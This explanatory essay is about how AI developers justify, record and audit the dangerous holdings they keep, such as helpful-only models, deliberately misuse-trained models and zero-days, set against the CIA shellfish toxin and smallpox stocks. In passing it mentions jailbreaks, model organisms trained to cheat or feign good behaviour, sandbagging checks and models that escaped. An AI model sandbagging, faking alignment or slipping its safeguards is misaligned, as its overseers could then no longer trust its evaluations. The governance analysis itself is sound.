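# How AI developers justify, record and audit the dangerous capabilities they keep for research

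## What AI developers keep, and what an exemption is

Companies that build advanced AI models keep things they would not release. These include models that will carry out any request, models that researchers deliberately trained to be dangerous, notes on unfixed flaws in widely used software, files of hazardous biological data, and finished models that the company decided not to sell. The companies say they need this material for research, safety testing or defence, and often they do. They also work under rules about such material, some written by the companies themselves and some by legislators. Keeping it usually means that somebody set a rule aside or that no rule applied, and outsiders can seldom find out which.

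### Models and the measures around them

A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies the files has the model. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help cause mass harm, such as designing a weapon or hacking without human direction. It is separate from disobedience. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model can do harm by obediently helping a malicious user. Evaluators therefore test what a particular person could accomplish with the model, or what the model could accomplish alone.

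Safeguards are measures that prevent or detect harmful use. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model turns down harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags the harmful ones. Monitoring means that people or programs watch what the model does. A developer who removes refusals normally produces another set of weights, which an auditor could in principle find on a disk and count. Running the model without its classifier leaves the weights unchanged, so the auditor has no extra set to find.

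A helpful-only model complies with every request because its developers removed its refusal training or never gave it any. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* gives two research uses for such models. The first is measuring what a model knows about subjects such as biological weapons or hacking. An ordinary model often refuses questions about these subjects, and testers can't learn from a refusal what it knows. The second is sensitive AI research that an ordinary model might resist, such as training a new model with different values.

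Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts released models that employees run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. Companies may use a model internally long before they release or announce it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Companies define internal deployment differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates "research", in which staff train, test and use models in sealed-off environments, from "internal deployment", in which employees use them for practical work. A hacking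 test on an unreleased model would be research under OpenAI's definition and internal use under Delaney's, and the safeguards that apply can depend on the label.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, eleven describe security for model weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. Some developers also write risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models and the strength of their safeguards.

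### The kinds of holding

A holding is anything a developer keeps that confers a dangerous capability, whether weights, data, exploits or test records.

The clearest example of a dangerous capability that developers keep is a model without safeguards, either a helpful-only version or an ordinary one running with its classifiers off. A thief or a malicious employee could use it to get help with a pathogen or a cyberattack without being refused. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that the risk begins as soon as a developer possesses the model. Withdrawing a model from sale stops customers from misusing it, and ending internal use stops staff from doing so, but the weights can still be stolen.

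Developers also train models to be dangerous, to find out how bad the worst case would be. Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss for anyone to download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it as an attacker might, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The trained model was still less capable than OpenAI o3, a model with secret weights that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields, and this counted in favour of release. A thief who took such a model would save the work of making it. That may be a small advantage with gpt-oss, because anyone with the skill can download the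 original and repeat the training, but it could be a large one with a model whose weights are secret. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, includes "model organisms" in its list of models that companies ought to inventory. Researchers train these to cheat, feign good behaviour or underperform on purpose so that they can study the behaviour. A stolen one could misbehave in any system it was connected to.

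Developers whose models are good at hacking also come to hold undisclosed software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is working code that uses a flaw. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale because it could find and exploit zero-days on its own. A stolen list of such flaws would expose computers running the software to attack until the makers issued repairs and users installed them. Even a careful finder has to keep dangerous secrets for a while, because the custom is to tell the maker privately and say nothing in public until a repair exists.

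Hazardous data includes biological training data, sets of test questions with their answers, and transcripts of tests. Someone who stole this data could use it to train the same dangerous capability into another model. A transcript might also contain instructions that the thief could follow without a model.

Shelved models are those that a company finished or nearly finished, then held back or retired. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, saying that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson replied.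 Whoever stole such a model might get the strongest one anywhere, with barely any testing by outsiders.

The likelihood of theft depends on security, and published assessments have found weaknesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at about level 3 of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not a capable state. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic conceded that it had not achieved defence against sophisticated insiders.

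### Three forms of exemption

An exemption allows a developer to keep or use a holding when a rule would otherwise require the developer to destroy it or apply a safeguard. It can be a written exception, a gap in the rule or an unwritten practice, and these leave very different traces.

If a framework requires a classifier on every model above a certain level, and a manager signs a form letting a biology team run one such model without a classifier for six weeks, that form is a written exception. The form records who signed it and when, and an auditor can ask whether the team stopped after six weeks.

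Some rules have a gap where they never covered research, so nobody has to sign an exemption for it. In Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before deployment but only security controls during development. Wider safeguards during development are required only from the next level, "Critical". Laws have similar gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines a United States federal bill that defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover a model kept in-house. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read that exclusion narrowly, as covering a model organism for safety research but not a model that speeds up commercial development.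 The limits of the exclusion are untested. Such gaps may also be narrower than they seem, since *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public release, so a developer may think it needs no permission when a regulator would say it does.

A habit is a practice that nobody has written down. For example, engineers keep an old helpful-only version because storage is cheap and somebody may want it, or a test team always switches the classifiers off because the last team did. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that small research variants of a public model may never be evaluated, in which case nobody learns whether they crossed a level at which the framework would have required action. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in a 2026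 cyber test that went wrong. The word "intentionally" confirms that someone made a choice, but not whether the choice rested on a signed exception, a gap or a habit.

The obvious remedy is a register that lists every exemption with its purpose, approver, users, expiry date and final disposal. But a company that fills its register by collecting signed forms will record only the written exemptions it already knew about and miss the unwritten ones.

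### The reasons, and the objection to them

The most persuasive reason for an exemption is the need to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. Testing a version that refuses shows how well the refusals work, but not what an attacker could do after getting around them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for mandatory disclosure of a model's risks before safeguards are applied, and found that companies' reports rarely gave results from both before and after. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says it ran models with reduced safeguards in its 2026 cyber tests "to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

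In the same document, OpenAI makes the argument from defence, describing a "defender's window", a brief period in which the people who protect computer systems can use advanced models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable models. Developers also point to scientific value. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Developers also keep shelved models in the hope of making them safe enough to release later.

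Some of these reasons last longer than others. Measurement justifies keeping a model only until the test ends, although the testers may want the old version for comparison with the next one. A software flaw loses most of its value, and most of its danger, once users have installed the fix. Scientific value and later use could justify keeping a model forever, because a model that proves theorems stays useful and later use has no set date.

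The standard objection is that the company that wants the research also decides whether the danger is acceptable and then writes the report. Gioino quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI: "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) observe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even within the company, senior managers, the board and employees on other projects may not know whether the people in charge of a safety framework are following it.

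Developers can reply that they know their holdings best and that every outsider with access is another possible leak. Homewood and colleagues themselves cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. Companies also don't always decide in their own favour. OpenAI took a misbehaving internal model out of use in 2026 although no law required it to, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. But the public heard about the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

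### Six questions

Anyone who wants to judge an exemption without relying on the holder's good faith needs answers to six questions.

1. **For what purpose?** The answer has to be narrow enough that someone could tell when the purpose is fulfilled. "Safety research" is too wide. "To measure whether this model helps beginners plan a biological attack" will do.
2. **Approved by whom?** It matters whether the approver also wants the results. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group may review safety decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, OpenAI says; "may" leaves room for decisions that the group never sees.
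3. **Used by whom?** Users are not always employees. In one Anthropic trial, contractors hired through two outside firms had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons, some of them with a version of Claude without safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Delaney and colleagues want companies to count separately the people who can send a model requests, those who can retrain it and those who can reach its weights.
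4. **Recorded where?** A decision in a chat message is hard to find a year later. OpenAI has itself argued, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that a developer should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, that is, training by trial and reward.
5. **Ending when, and how?** An exemption can end with deletion, with the safeguards going back on, or with a fresh decision to continue. Retired models are easy to overlook, and Delaney and colleagues ask for the rules on access to their weights too.
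6. **Checked by whom?** The checker should be someone other than the approver and the users.

### Two kinds of auditor and two kinds of audit

Internal auditors are employees who report to the board rather than to the managers they check. They already work under the company's security rules, so their access adds little risk of a leak. Other people are more likely to believe external auditors, and employees sometimes tell them things they have not told their own managers, Homewood and colleagues note. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI began preparing such an arrangement with four organisations in November 2026 (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If secrecy prevents the assessor from publishing the evidence, the company can add a company attestation, a formal statement that a fact the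 assessor learned is accurate.

Whoever audits the register needs a completeness test, a check that it lists everything the company holds. Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into policies and organisation charts, internal reports, interviews and outside inquiries, and technical information such as codebases and monitoring systems. A completeness test depends on the technical information, because an auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff will miss any holdings that nobody mentioned.

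A compliance audit checks whether the company followed a rule, while an adequacy audit assesses whether the rule, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to control the danger. Suppose a framework lets any team leader approve a helpful-only model, and every such model has a team leader's signature. The company would pass a compliance audit, but an adequacy audit would examine why team leaders can approve models they want for themselves. If the rule has a gap, a compliance audit has no breach to find. Lawmakers have so far required only compliance audits, which are easier. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety plans, but those audits will not cover whether the plans are any good, Transformer reports.

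## Toxins, smallpox virus and nerve agents kept for research

Governments wrote research exemptions long before AI developers did. When they banned a weapon or eradicated a disease, they usually let a few laboratories keep samples, and somebody had to decide who could keep what, and for how long. In 1970 a small group of CIA scientists decided on their own to keep a poison covered by a presidential destruction order, and their superiors didn't find out for five years. The known stocks of smallpox virus have been supervised far better, but governments have been postponing their destruction since 1993.

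### The CIA's shellfish toxin

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), whose addressees included CIA director Richard Helms, replaced the category of "chemical and biological warfare" with a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. Toxins did not fit neatly into either, because they are poisons that living things make but are not themselves alive. In *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger called for a study of the question by mid-January, with a copy to Helms.

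On 14 February 1970 Nixon extended his decision to toxins. He ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons, and of all toxin stocks "not required for a research program, for defensive purposes only". A formal memorandum six days later confined military research on toxins to defence, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Toxins*. The wording of the exemption did not specify how much could be kept or who would approve keeping it.

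The main source for what happened next is the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of hearings that Senator Frank Church chaired in September 1975. Since 1952 the CIA had paid Army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland to develop poisons and devices for delivering them, in a project code-named MKNAOMI. One was shellfish toxin, a poison that attacks the nervous system and kills very quickly. The CIA is known to have issued it for an operation only once, in 1960, on a pin inside a silver dollar, so that a U-2 spy plane pilot could choose to kill himself. By the late 1960s the project did little except maintain a stockpile.

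Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the CIA's Chemistry Branch, learned of Nixon's orders from a newspaper. In February 1970 he drafted a memorandum to Helms, for a more senior official to sign, that gave Helms the option of moving the CIA's stock to a private laboratory in Baltimore for no more than $75,000 a year. Gordon's division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, decided not to send it and to end the project. Gordon then told the Army it could do what it wanted with the stock. By his account, somebody at Fort Detrick called some days later and offered to return the toxin before the Army listed it for destruction. He discussed the offer with his project officer and a consultant, accepted it, and told nobody above him.

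Charles Senseney, the Army engineer whom Gordon named as the caller, denied making the call. He thought the Army had simply asked the CIA what to do with the agency's property, and that the CIA had wanted the toxin back. So five years later, nobody could establish who had first proposed keeping it.

Nobody could produce a written destruction order from inside the CIA either. Senator Walter Mondale said the committee and the agency had searched and found "not a single document". Helms and his deputy remembered clear instructions going out. Gordon swore that none had reached him, and said he would have been "a darned fool" not to search the laboratory if one had. A written order with a list of recipients would have shown who was right. If Gordon had received one, he could have kept the toxin only by asking for an exception or knowingly disobeying.

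The military did put its instructions in writing. Robert Andrews, a Defense Department adviser, told the Church Committee that a directive of 9 January 1970 required a complete inventory of biological agents and munitions from six Fort Detrick laboratories. Later messages added toxins. The Army then destroyed its stocks with great ceremony. According to Senator Charles Mathias, it repeated the procedure three or four times after the agents were gone, much of it in public, to convince the world. Observers could have learned a good deal about the material at Fort Detrick this way, but nothing about what was kept in a freezer in Washington.

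Some of the Army's toxin seems to have ended up in that freezer. Gordon expected to receive 5 grams, but the CIA eventually found about 11. Senator Richard Schweiker compared the inventories from 1970, which listed 5.2 grams belonging to the CIA and 2.8 grams to the Army. Even if the Army had handed over everything on both lists, that made only 8 grams, and about 3 grams had come from a source on neither list. William Colby, who ran the CIA by 1975, could not explain the surplus. He had not had the substance tested and was relying on the labels, the surviving records and his staff's memories.

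### What counted as research

Gordon claimed that Nixon's order did not cover the shellfish toxin. He regarded the toxin as a chemical, and Nixon had not ordered the destruction of chemical weapons. He also read the order as binding only the Defense Department, which did not include the CIA. He never claimed that anyone had granted him an exception.

Neither argument holds up well. Mondale read out the February 1970 policy, which covered toxins whether they came from biological processes or "chemical synthesis", and complained that Gordon kept switching between the two defences. Gordon's draft memorandum also counts against him, because it listed the shellfish poison and mentioned that Nixon had added toxins to his order. If Gordon had thought the CIA was free to keep its stock, he would have had little reason to ask Helms to choose. Gordon replied that the draft concerned the whole stockpile,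 which was mostly biological agents. He also said his group had not thought to consult a lawyer because they saw the matter as technical.

The argument about quantity was harder to settle because the exemption set no limit. Gordon said that 5 grams or more was realistic for research, since immunisation work would use a considerable amount. Colby called the quantity excessive. Church had heard that 11 grams was about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced, and a CIA witness had told the committee that this amount could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it. The CIA's handling of the toxin was better evidence of its purpose. Nobody ran an experiment on it in five years, and the project's 1967 objectives had been to stockpile lethal materials for operations, with no mention of defence.

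Gordon explained that the toxin had been very expensive to make and that somebody might one day have an "operational need" for it. Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's internal inquiry, thought the scientists were so impressed by its value that they "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". Stevens was probably right, and the reason he gave has nothing to do with research.

### How the CIA found it

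The discovery began in late April 1975, when an officer with no direct part in the Fort Detrick project mentioned it. Since 1973 the CIA's directors had repeatedly told employees to report anything questionable in the agency's past. The people who knew the project believed the Army had destroyed everything, but Stevens's inquiry found no record confirming this. Staff searched the CIA's laboratory storage, and on 20 May they found the toxin, along with 8 milligrams of cobra venom, in a little-used vault of about 8 by 10 feet.

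An ordinary stock check would have found the cans sooner. Gordon's branch did not log them when they arrived and took no inventory while he was there. He told the senators he was not sure anyone ever inventories a storeroom, because nothing goes in or out. About 15 people had access to the vault over the years, so one man could hardly have kept the secret by himself. The CIA's internal auditor, the inspector general, had written about the poison programme in 1963. When Stevens first asked about that report, people who should have known played it down, and he admitted that he pursued it less vigorously as a result.

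Names also caused confusion. Colby did not know the project's code name until one of his officers remembered it. Stevens could not trace the label on the cans, "P600", but Senseney immediately recognised it as the funding reference for the CIA's work at Fort Detrick.

At the time of the hearings the CIA still had the toxin, under 24-hour guard, because it was evidence. Medical researchers had asked Colby not to destroy it, and he was willing to give it to them if the committee agreed. Nixon's announcement had given immunisation research as an example of a permitted use, so Gordon's superiors may well have been able to find a legitimate recipient for the toxin in 1970 if he had asked them.

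Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reports that Helms called the episode "an aberration". He may have been right, but Colby told the senators he could not rule out that another officer had hidden something elsewhere. Time also reported that the same vault held other poisons that counted as exempt because nobody intended them as general weapons of war. Colby conceded there was "a technical argument" about which of them the order covered.

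### Smallpox virus and the moving deadline

Smallpox killed up to 30 per cent of the people who caught it. Vaccination had eradicated it by 1980. Two laboratories are authorised to keep the live virus, called variola, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other a government laboratory in Russia. Both hold it openly, and the World Health Organization (WHO) inspects them.

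WHO first scheduled the smallpox virus stocks for destruction in 1993. The date slipped under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted to continue research in case the disease came back, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, settled on June 1999, according to WHO's history of the dispute. In 1999 the Assembly let the laboratories keep the virus temporarily, and in 2002 it extended the permission. In 2007 it asked for a major review of the research, to be discussed in 2011, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). The 2011 meeting postponed the decision for another three years. Iran led the opposition to a plan backed by the United States and Russia to set a date for destruction in 2016, MyJoyOnline reported.

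The terms of the 2002 extension help to explain why this keeps happening. In the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* resolution, member states authorised "further, temporary, retention" for research that was to be time-limited and periodically reviewed. They set no end date, but agreed to propose one when the research results allowed a consensus on timing. The virus therefore stays until member states agree that the research has delivered enough, and a country that wants to keep the virus can withhold its agreement. If permission had instead expired every few years unless the Assembly renewed it, the research might still have continued, but the countries that wanted to keep the virus would have had to persuade the Assembly each time and show what the research had produced since the last renewal.

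There is a serious case for keeping the smallpox virus stocks. Even PHM, a campaign group that wants them destroyed, acknowledges in its notes that many countries used countermeasures designed for smallpox during the recent mpox outbreak. Researchers also can't know in advance when they will have learned enough about a disease that might return. But an accident or theft could restart an epidemic that took decades to end. Each new research aim also gives a reason to postpone destruction, and after thirty years it is hard to call the arrangement temporary.

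The supervision is much better than the deadline. Since 1999 an international committee has overseen all research that uses live variola, along with the two-yearly safety and security inspections of both sites, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, so scientists who want to use the virus answer to people outside their own laboratory. WHO (2026) reports that the inspection in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026 found nothing that required immediate correction but identified some areas for improvement, and that WHO asked for a follow-up plan. The inspectors read documents, toured the facility, talked to staff and checked progress since the previous visit. The Church Committee found no sign that anybody had done any of this for the CIA's vault.

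However, inspectors at the two authorised sites can't find smallpox virus kept elsewhere. In 2014, forgotten vials of the virus turned up at another United States government laboratory. No committee had approved them and no inspector had checked them, because nobody knew they were there.

The Assembly has still not had the virus destroyed. Before its 2024 meeting, member states were considering whether and how smallpox research should continue, according to PHM's notes, and Atlanta still had its stock when it was inspected in spring 2026. Agreement may be getting harder to reach. The United States, which holds one of the two stocks, was absent from the Assembly in May 2026 for the first time, and WHO's members suspended its voting rights for 2027 over unpaid fees, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. WHO was still able to inspect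 the Atlanta laboratory a few weeks before that meeting.

### Nerve agents and limits by weight

Nixon's destruction orders did not cover nerve agents. Gordon described two families of these agents to the senators: G agents, which evaporate and kill people who breathe them in, and V agents, which the body absorbs. In 1975 the Army still had stocks of lethal chemical agents and was researching them, so it suited Gordon to call his toxin a chemical.

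The Chemical Weapons Convention bans nerve agents as weapons but lets governments keep small amounts for research. It lists the most dangerous chemicals in Schedule 1 and limits them by weight, so compliance can be checked by measuring the stock rather than arguing about how much research needs.

Suppose, for example, that Nixon's order had allowed each laboratory to keep 5 grams of shellfish toxin for research, the amount Gordon thought he was getting. A laboratory that already had 5 grams would have had to use up or destroy some before accepting more. The CIA's vault, with 11 grams, would have been 6 grams over the limit, and an inspector could have established that by weighing the toxin, without asking what it was for.

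The limit has to depend on how lethal the poison is, though. By an estimate given to Church's committee, even 5 grams could kill more than 6,000 people. A limit on each laboratory is also easy to get around. Ten laboratories with 4 grams each would hold 40 grams, nearly four times what was in the vault, without any of them exceeding the limit. There has to be a national limit as well, and if laboratories below the individual limit don't have to report what they hold, nobody can tell whether the country has reached it.

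An inspector also can't tell from a stockpile's weight why it is being kept. If the CIA had kept only 4 grams of toxin in its freezer for five years and done no research with it, it would have met this hypothetical limit but still broken Nixon's order. An inspector needs to weigh the toxin and also read the laboratory's notebooks to check that the research exists.

### What carries over to model weights

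Materials like these have mass, so an auditor can check the recorded amounts with arithmetic. If a laboratory receives 10 grams of a toxin, uses 2 and destroys 3, it should have 5 grams left. Schweiker did a similar calculation at the hearing and found within minutes that at least one inventory was wrong or incomplete.

When an employee steals a model by copying its weights, the original file stays where it was, unchanged. A count of the registered copies is therefore correct both before and after the theft. Nobody will notice the extra copy unless they happen to search the place where it went.

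A cap on quantity does little to limit the danger from an AI model, because models are so easy to copy. Half of the CIA's toxin could have killed about half as many people, but a thief with one copy of a model can make a thousand more for almost nothing. Running a large model takes a lot of specialised hardware, which an auditor could count. But the same machines run harmless models too, so the auditor would learn what a company could run without learning which models it kept.

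Smallpox is the closer comparison to a model's weights, because a laboratory can grow more virus from a very small sample. A limit in grams would therefore achieve little, so the World Health Assembly controls where the virus is kept and which research projects may use it. A developer could likewise name the systems that may store a helpful-only model, treat a copy anywhere else as a breach, and have someone outside the team approve each project. But while a virus stays in its freezer until somebody moves it, weights have to be copied onto other machines before anyone can use them, and automatic backups may make further copies that nobody decided to create. Forgotten copies of a model are therefore likely to be far more common than forgotten vials of smallpox.

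The Army could destroy its biological agents publicly and permanently, but deleting one copy of a model leaves any others intact, and proving that none remain is a separate problem. A developer that still has the training data and code can also train a similar model again. While it can do so, deletion removes less of the danger than burning a poison does. The developer also has a weaker excuse for keeping the model than the CIA scientists had for keeping their toxin, because they believed there would be no future source of it.

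Software has some advantages for an auditor. A computer system can record every time somebody opens or copies a file, as long as the logging covers every route to it and the people under audit can't edit the log. The CIA relied on labels to identify its toxin, but an auditor can calculate a short digital fingerprint from a file of weights and compare it with the one in the register. If they match, it is the same file. However, any further training changes the fingerprint, so a slightly altered copy would look like an unknown model.

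AI developers could repeat these management failures in almost the same way. Nobody checked Gordon's storeroom because nothing in it moved, and a shelved model on an old storage system would attract just as little attention. A deletion order has to go in writing to everyone who has the files, and somebody has to get a reply from each of them. The register has to state what every internal code name refers to, or the next investigator will have the same problem Stevens had with "P600". People will also be tempted to keep things that were expensive to make. MKNAOMI cost about $3 million in total over 18 years, and training a leading AI model costs far more.

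## Models kept without safeguards for testing

Developers make helpful-only models because a refusal hides what a model can do. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers asked the model for long written answers about creating biological threats. The ordinary version scored zero because it refused. The researchers also trained a version to comply and to do better at biology. According to Wallace and colleagues, that version beat the human expert baseline on the same questions.

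### The case for measuring twice

Attackers can get past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round refusals) or by retraining the model through a customisation service that the company sells. They might also steal the model's weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, by researchers at FAR.AI, argues that a company can mislead readers if it reports only the tests run with safeguards or only those run without them.

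If a model has dangerous skills but reliably refuses to use them, the company may be able to sell access to it, as long as it guards the weights and is careful about letting customers retrain the model. If the model has the skills and often complies with harmful requests, it needs better safeguards before any release. A model that complies but lacks dangerous skills may be safe to release, although the company should fix the weak refusals before it builds a more capable successor. If a model lacks the skills and also refuses, even publishing its weights is probably safe.

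*Mind the Mitigation Gap* summarises a demonstration of this method by FAR.AI researchers on four models from early 2025. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions too innocent to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that a would-be weapon maker might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. GPT-4o therefore looked much riskier, a difference the knowledge test alone would not have shown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro knew less and also rarely complied. The researchers chose their cut-offs arbitrarily, so the results do not settle how risky the four models were.

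OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't explain how often it still refused, and Meta tested a model "without guardrails" that still refused requests. Google reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, even though customers could remove them by retraining the model on any data they chose. Google may have made a version without safeguards and not reported it, and its practice may have changed since then.

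Measuring twice has a cost, because the FAR.AI researchers consider the danger of theft particularly acute at companies that keep unsafeguarded weights for research.

### How helpful-only versions come about

While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saved copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots without it, and the final candidate for release. Some snapshots did better on questions about weapons, others on hacking or on working without supervision. Anthropic used the best score from any snapshot in its assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities.

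Pooling the scores is a cautious way to measure danger, because the released model may not match the best snapshot in every field. Pooling also gives the company a reason to make more helpful-only models. Opus 4.6 had more than one helpful-only version, so a register that listed only one would be incomplete.

In 2025, OpenAI described how it makes helpful-only models. It takes a nearly finished model and adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards complying with unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues found that this could bring refusals close to zero without lowering scores on general science questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company had made helpful-only versions of other recent models the same way, most recently of ChatGPT agent.

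The FAR.AI researchers point out that some developers teach helpfulness and refusal together, so they never have an unsafeguarded model to save and must train a helpful-only version separately. This should help an auditor, because somebody has to decide to start that training run on a particular date, and the company can require approval first. An early snapshot that never had safety training needs no such decision and stays in storage until somebody deletes it.

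The labels for these models are still imprecise. Anthropic described the helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.6 as models from which it had removed harmlessness training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, refers to a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". The descriptions may differ only in wording, but a model with reduced safety training might still refuse some requests. A register should therefore record how often each version refuses as well as what the company calls it.

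A model that never refuses may still give deliberately poor answers, which researchers call sandbagging. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and half-hearted help. Some of the sampled transcripts came from a helpful-only snapshot. Old transcripts are likely to stay in storage too, because researchers will need them to repeat such a check with a better grader.

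### Why old versions stay useful

In July 2026, Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Opus 5 on a simulated campaign of covert political influence. The helpful-only version fell well short of running such an operation by itself, and the fully trained version refused to take part. These results suggest that an attacker who got past the refusals would still not have had a model that could run the campaign alone.

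In September Anthropic put a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 through its influence test, and three weeks later it reported on one of Opus 5.5, which did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026.)

Comparisons like these give a developer a reason to keep an old version only when the test has changed. If the test is the same, the old scores are enough and the company can delete the model that produced them. Anthropic had updated its influence test by the time it reported on Opus 5, and after a change like that, a fair comparison requires running the old model again. A sensible rule would let testers keep the old version until they had run the new test on it, then require them to delete it or ask for more time.

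Some tests don't need a helpful-only model. Of the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself on gpt-oss, only the one with long written answers led to many refusals, because most of the others asked harmless questions about laboratory work. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused. OpenAI o3, which Wallace and colleagues used for comparison, refused 0.7 per cent of the time, so they used its public version. A team that asks for a helpful-only model should first have to run its test on the ordinary one and show that refusals spoil the result. The same rule should apply to switching off classifiers, as OpenAI did in the 2026 cyber test that went wrong.

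### Making a model worse on purpose

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues did more than remove the model's refusals. They used OpenAI's own training methods to imitate an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers gathered public question sets, in-house material and laboratory protocols from the internet. They had o3 insert errors into the protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. The altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on every other biology test that OpenAI ran itself. It also fell short of human experts at finding faults in protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to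 five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but this could have been chance. Neither the altered model nor o3 could break into any of five simulated networks without help. The altered model had a web browser but did not try to use it in 74 per cent of cases. Many of its failures had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches.

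The study is good evidence of what OpenAI could achieve in the time it had, but weaker evidence of the worst case. The researchers admit that their training sets were small, with no examples of real zero-days, and that they used fairly simple tools. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with better data might get further. But most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so the extra biology training may have added little to the altered model's danger.

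OpenAI had a strong reason to make the fine-tuned version. It was about to publish the original model's weights, after which it could neither add safeguards nor withdraw the model, so it had to know what other people could turn the model into. That reason is weaker for a model whose weights stay secret, but OpenAI had also made a "maliciously fine-tuned version" of o4-mini, one of its closed models, and shared test results from it with outside reviewers.

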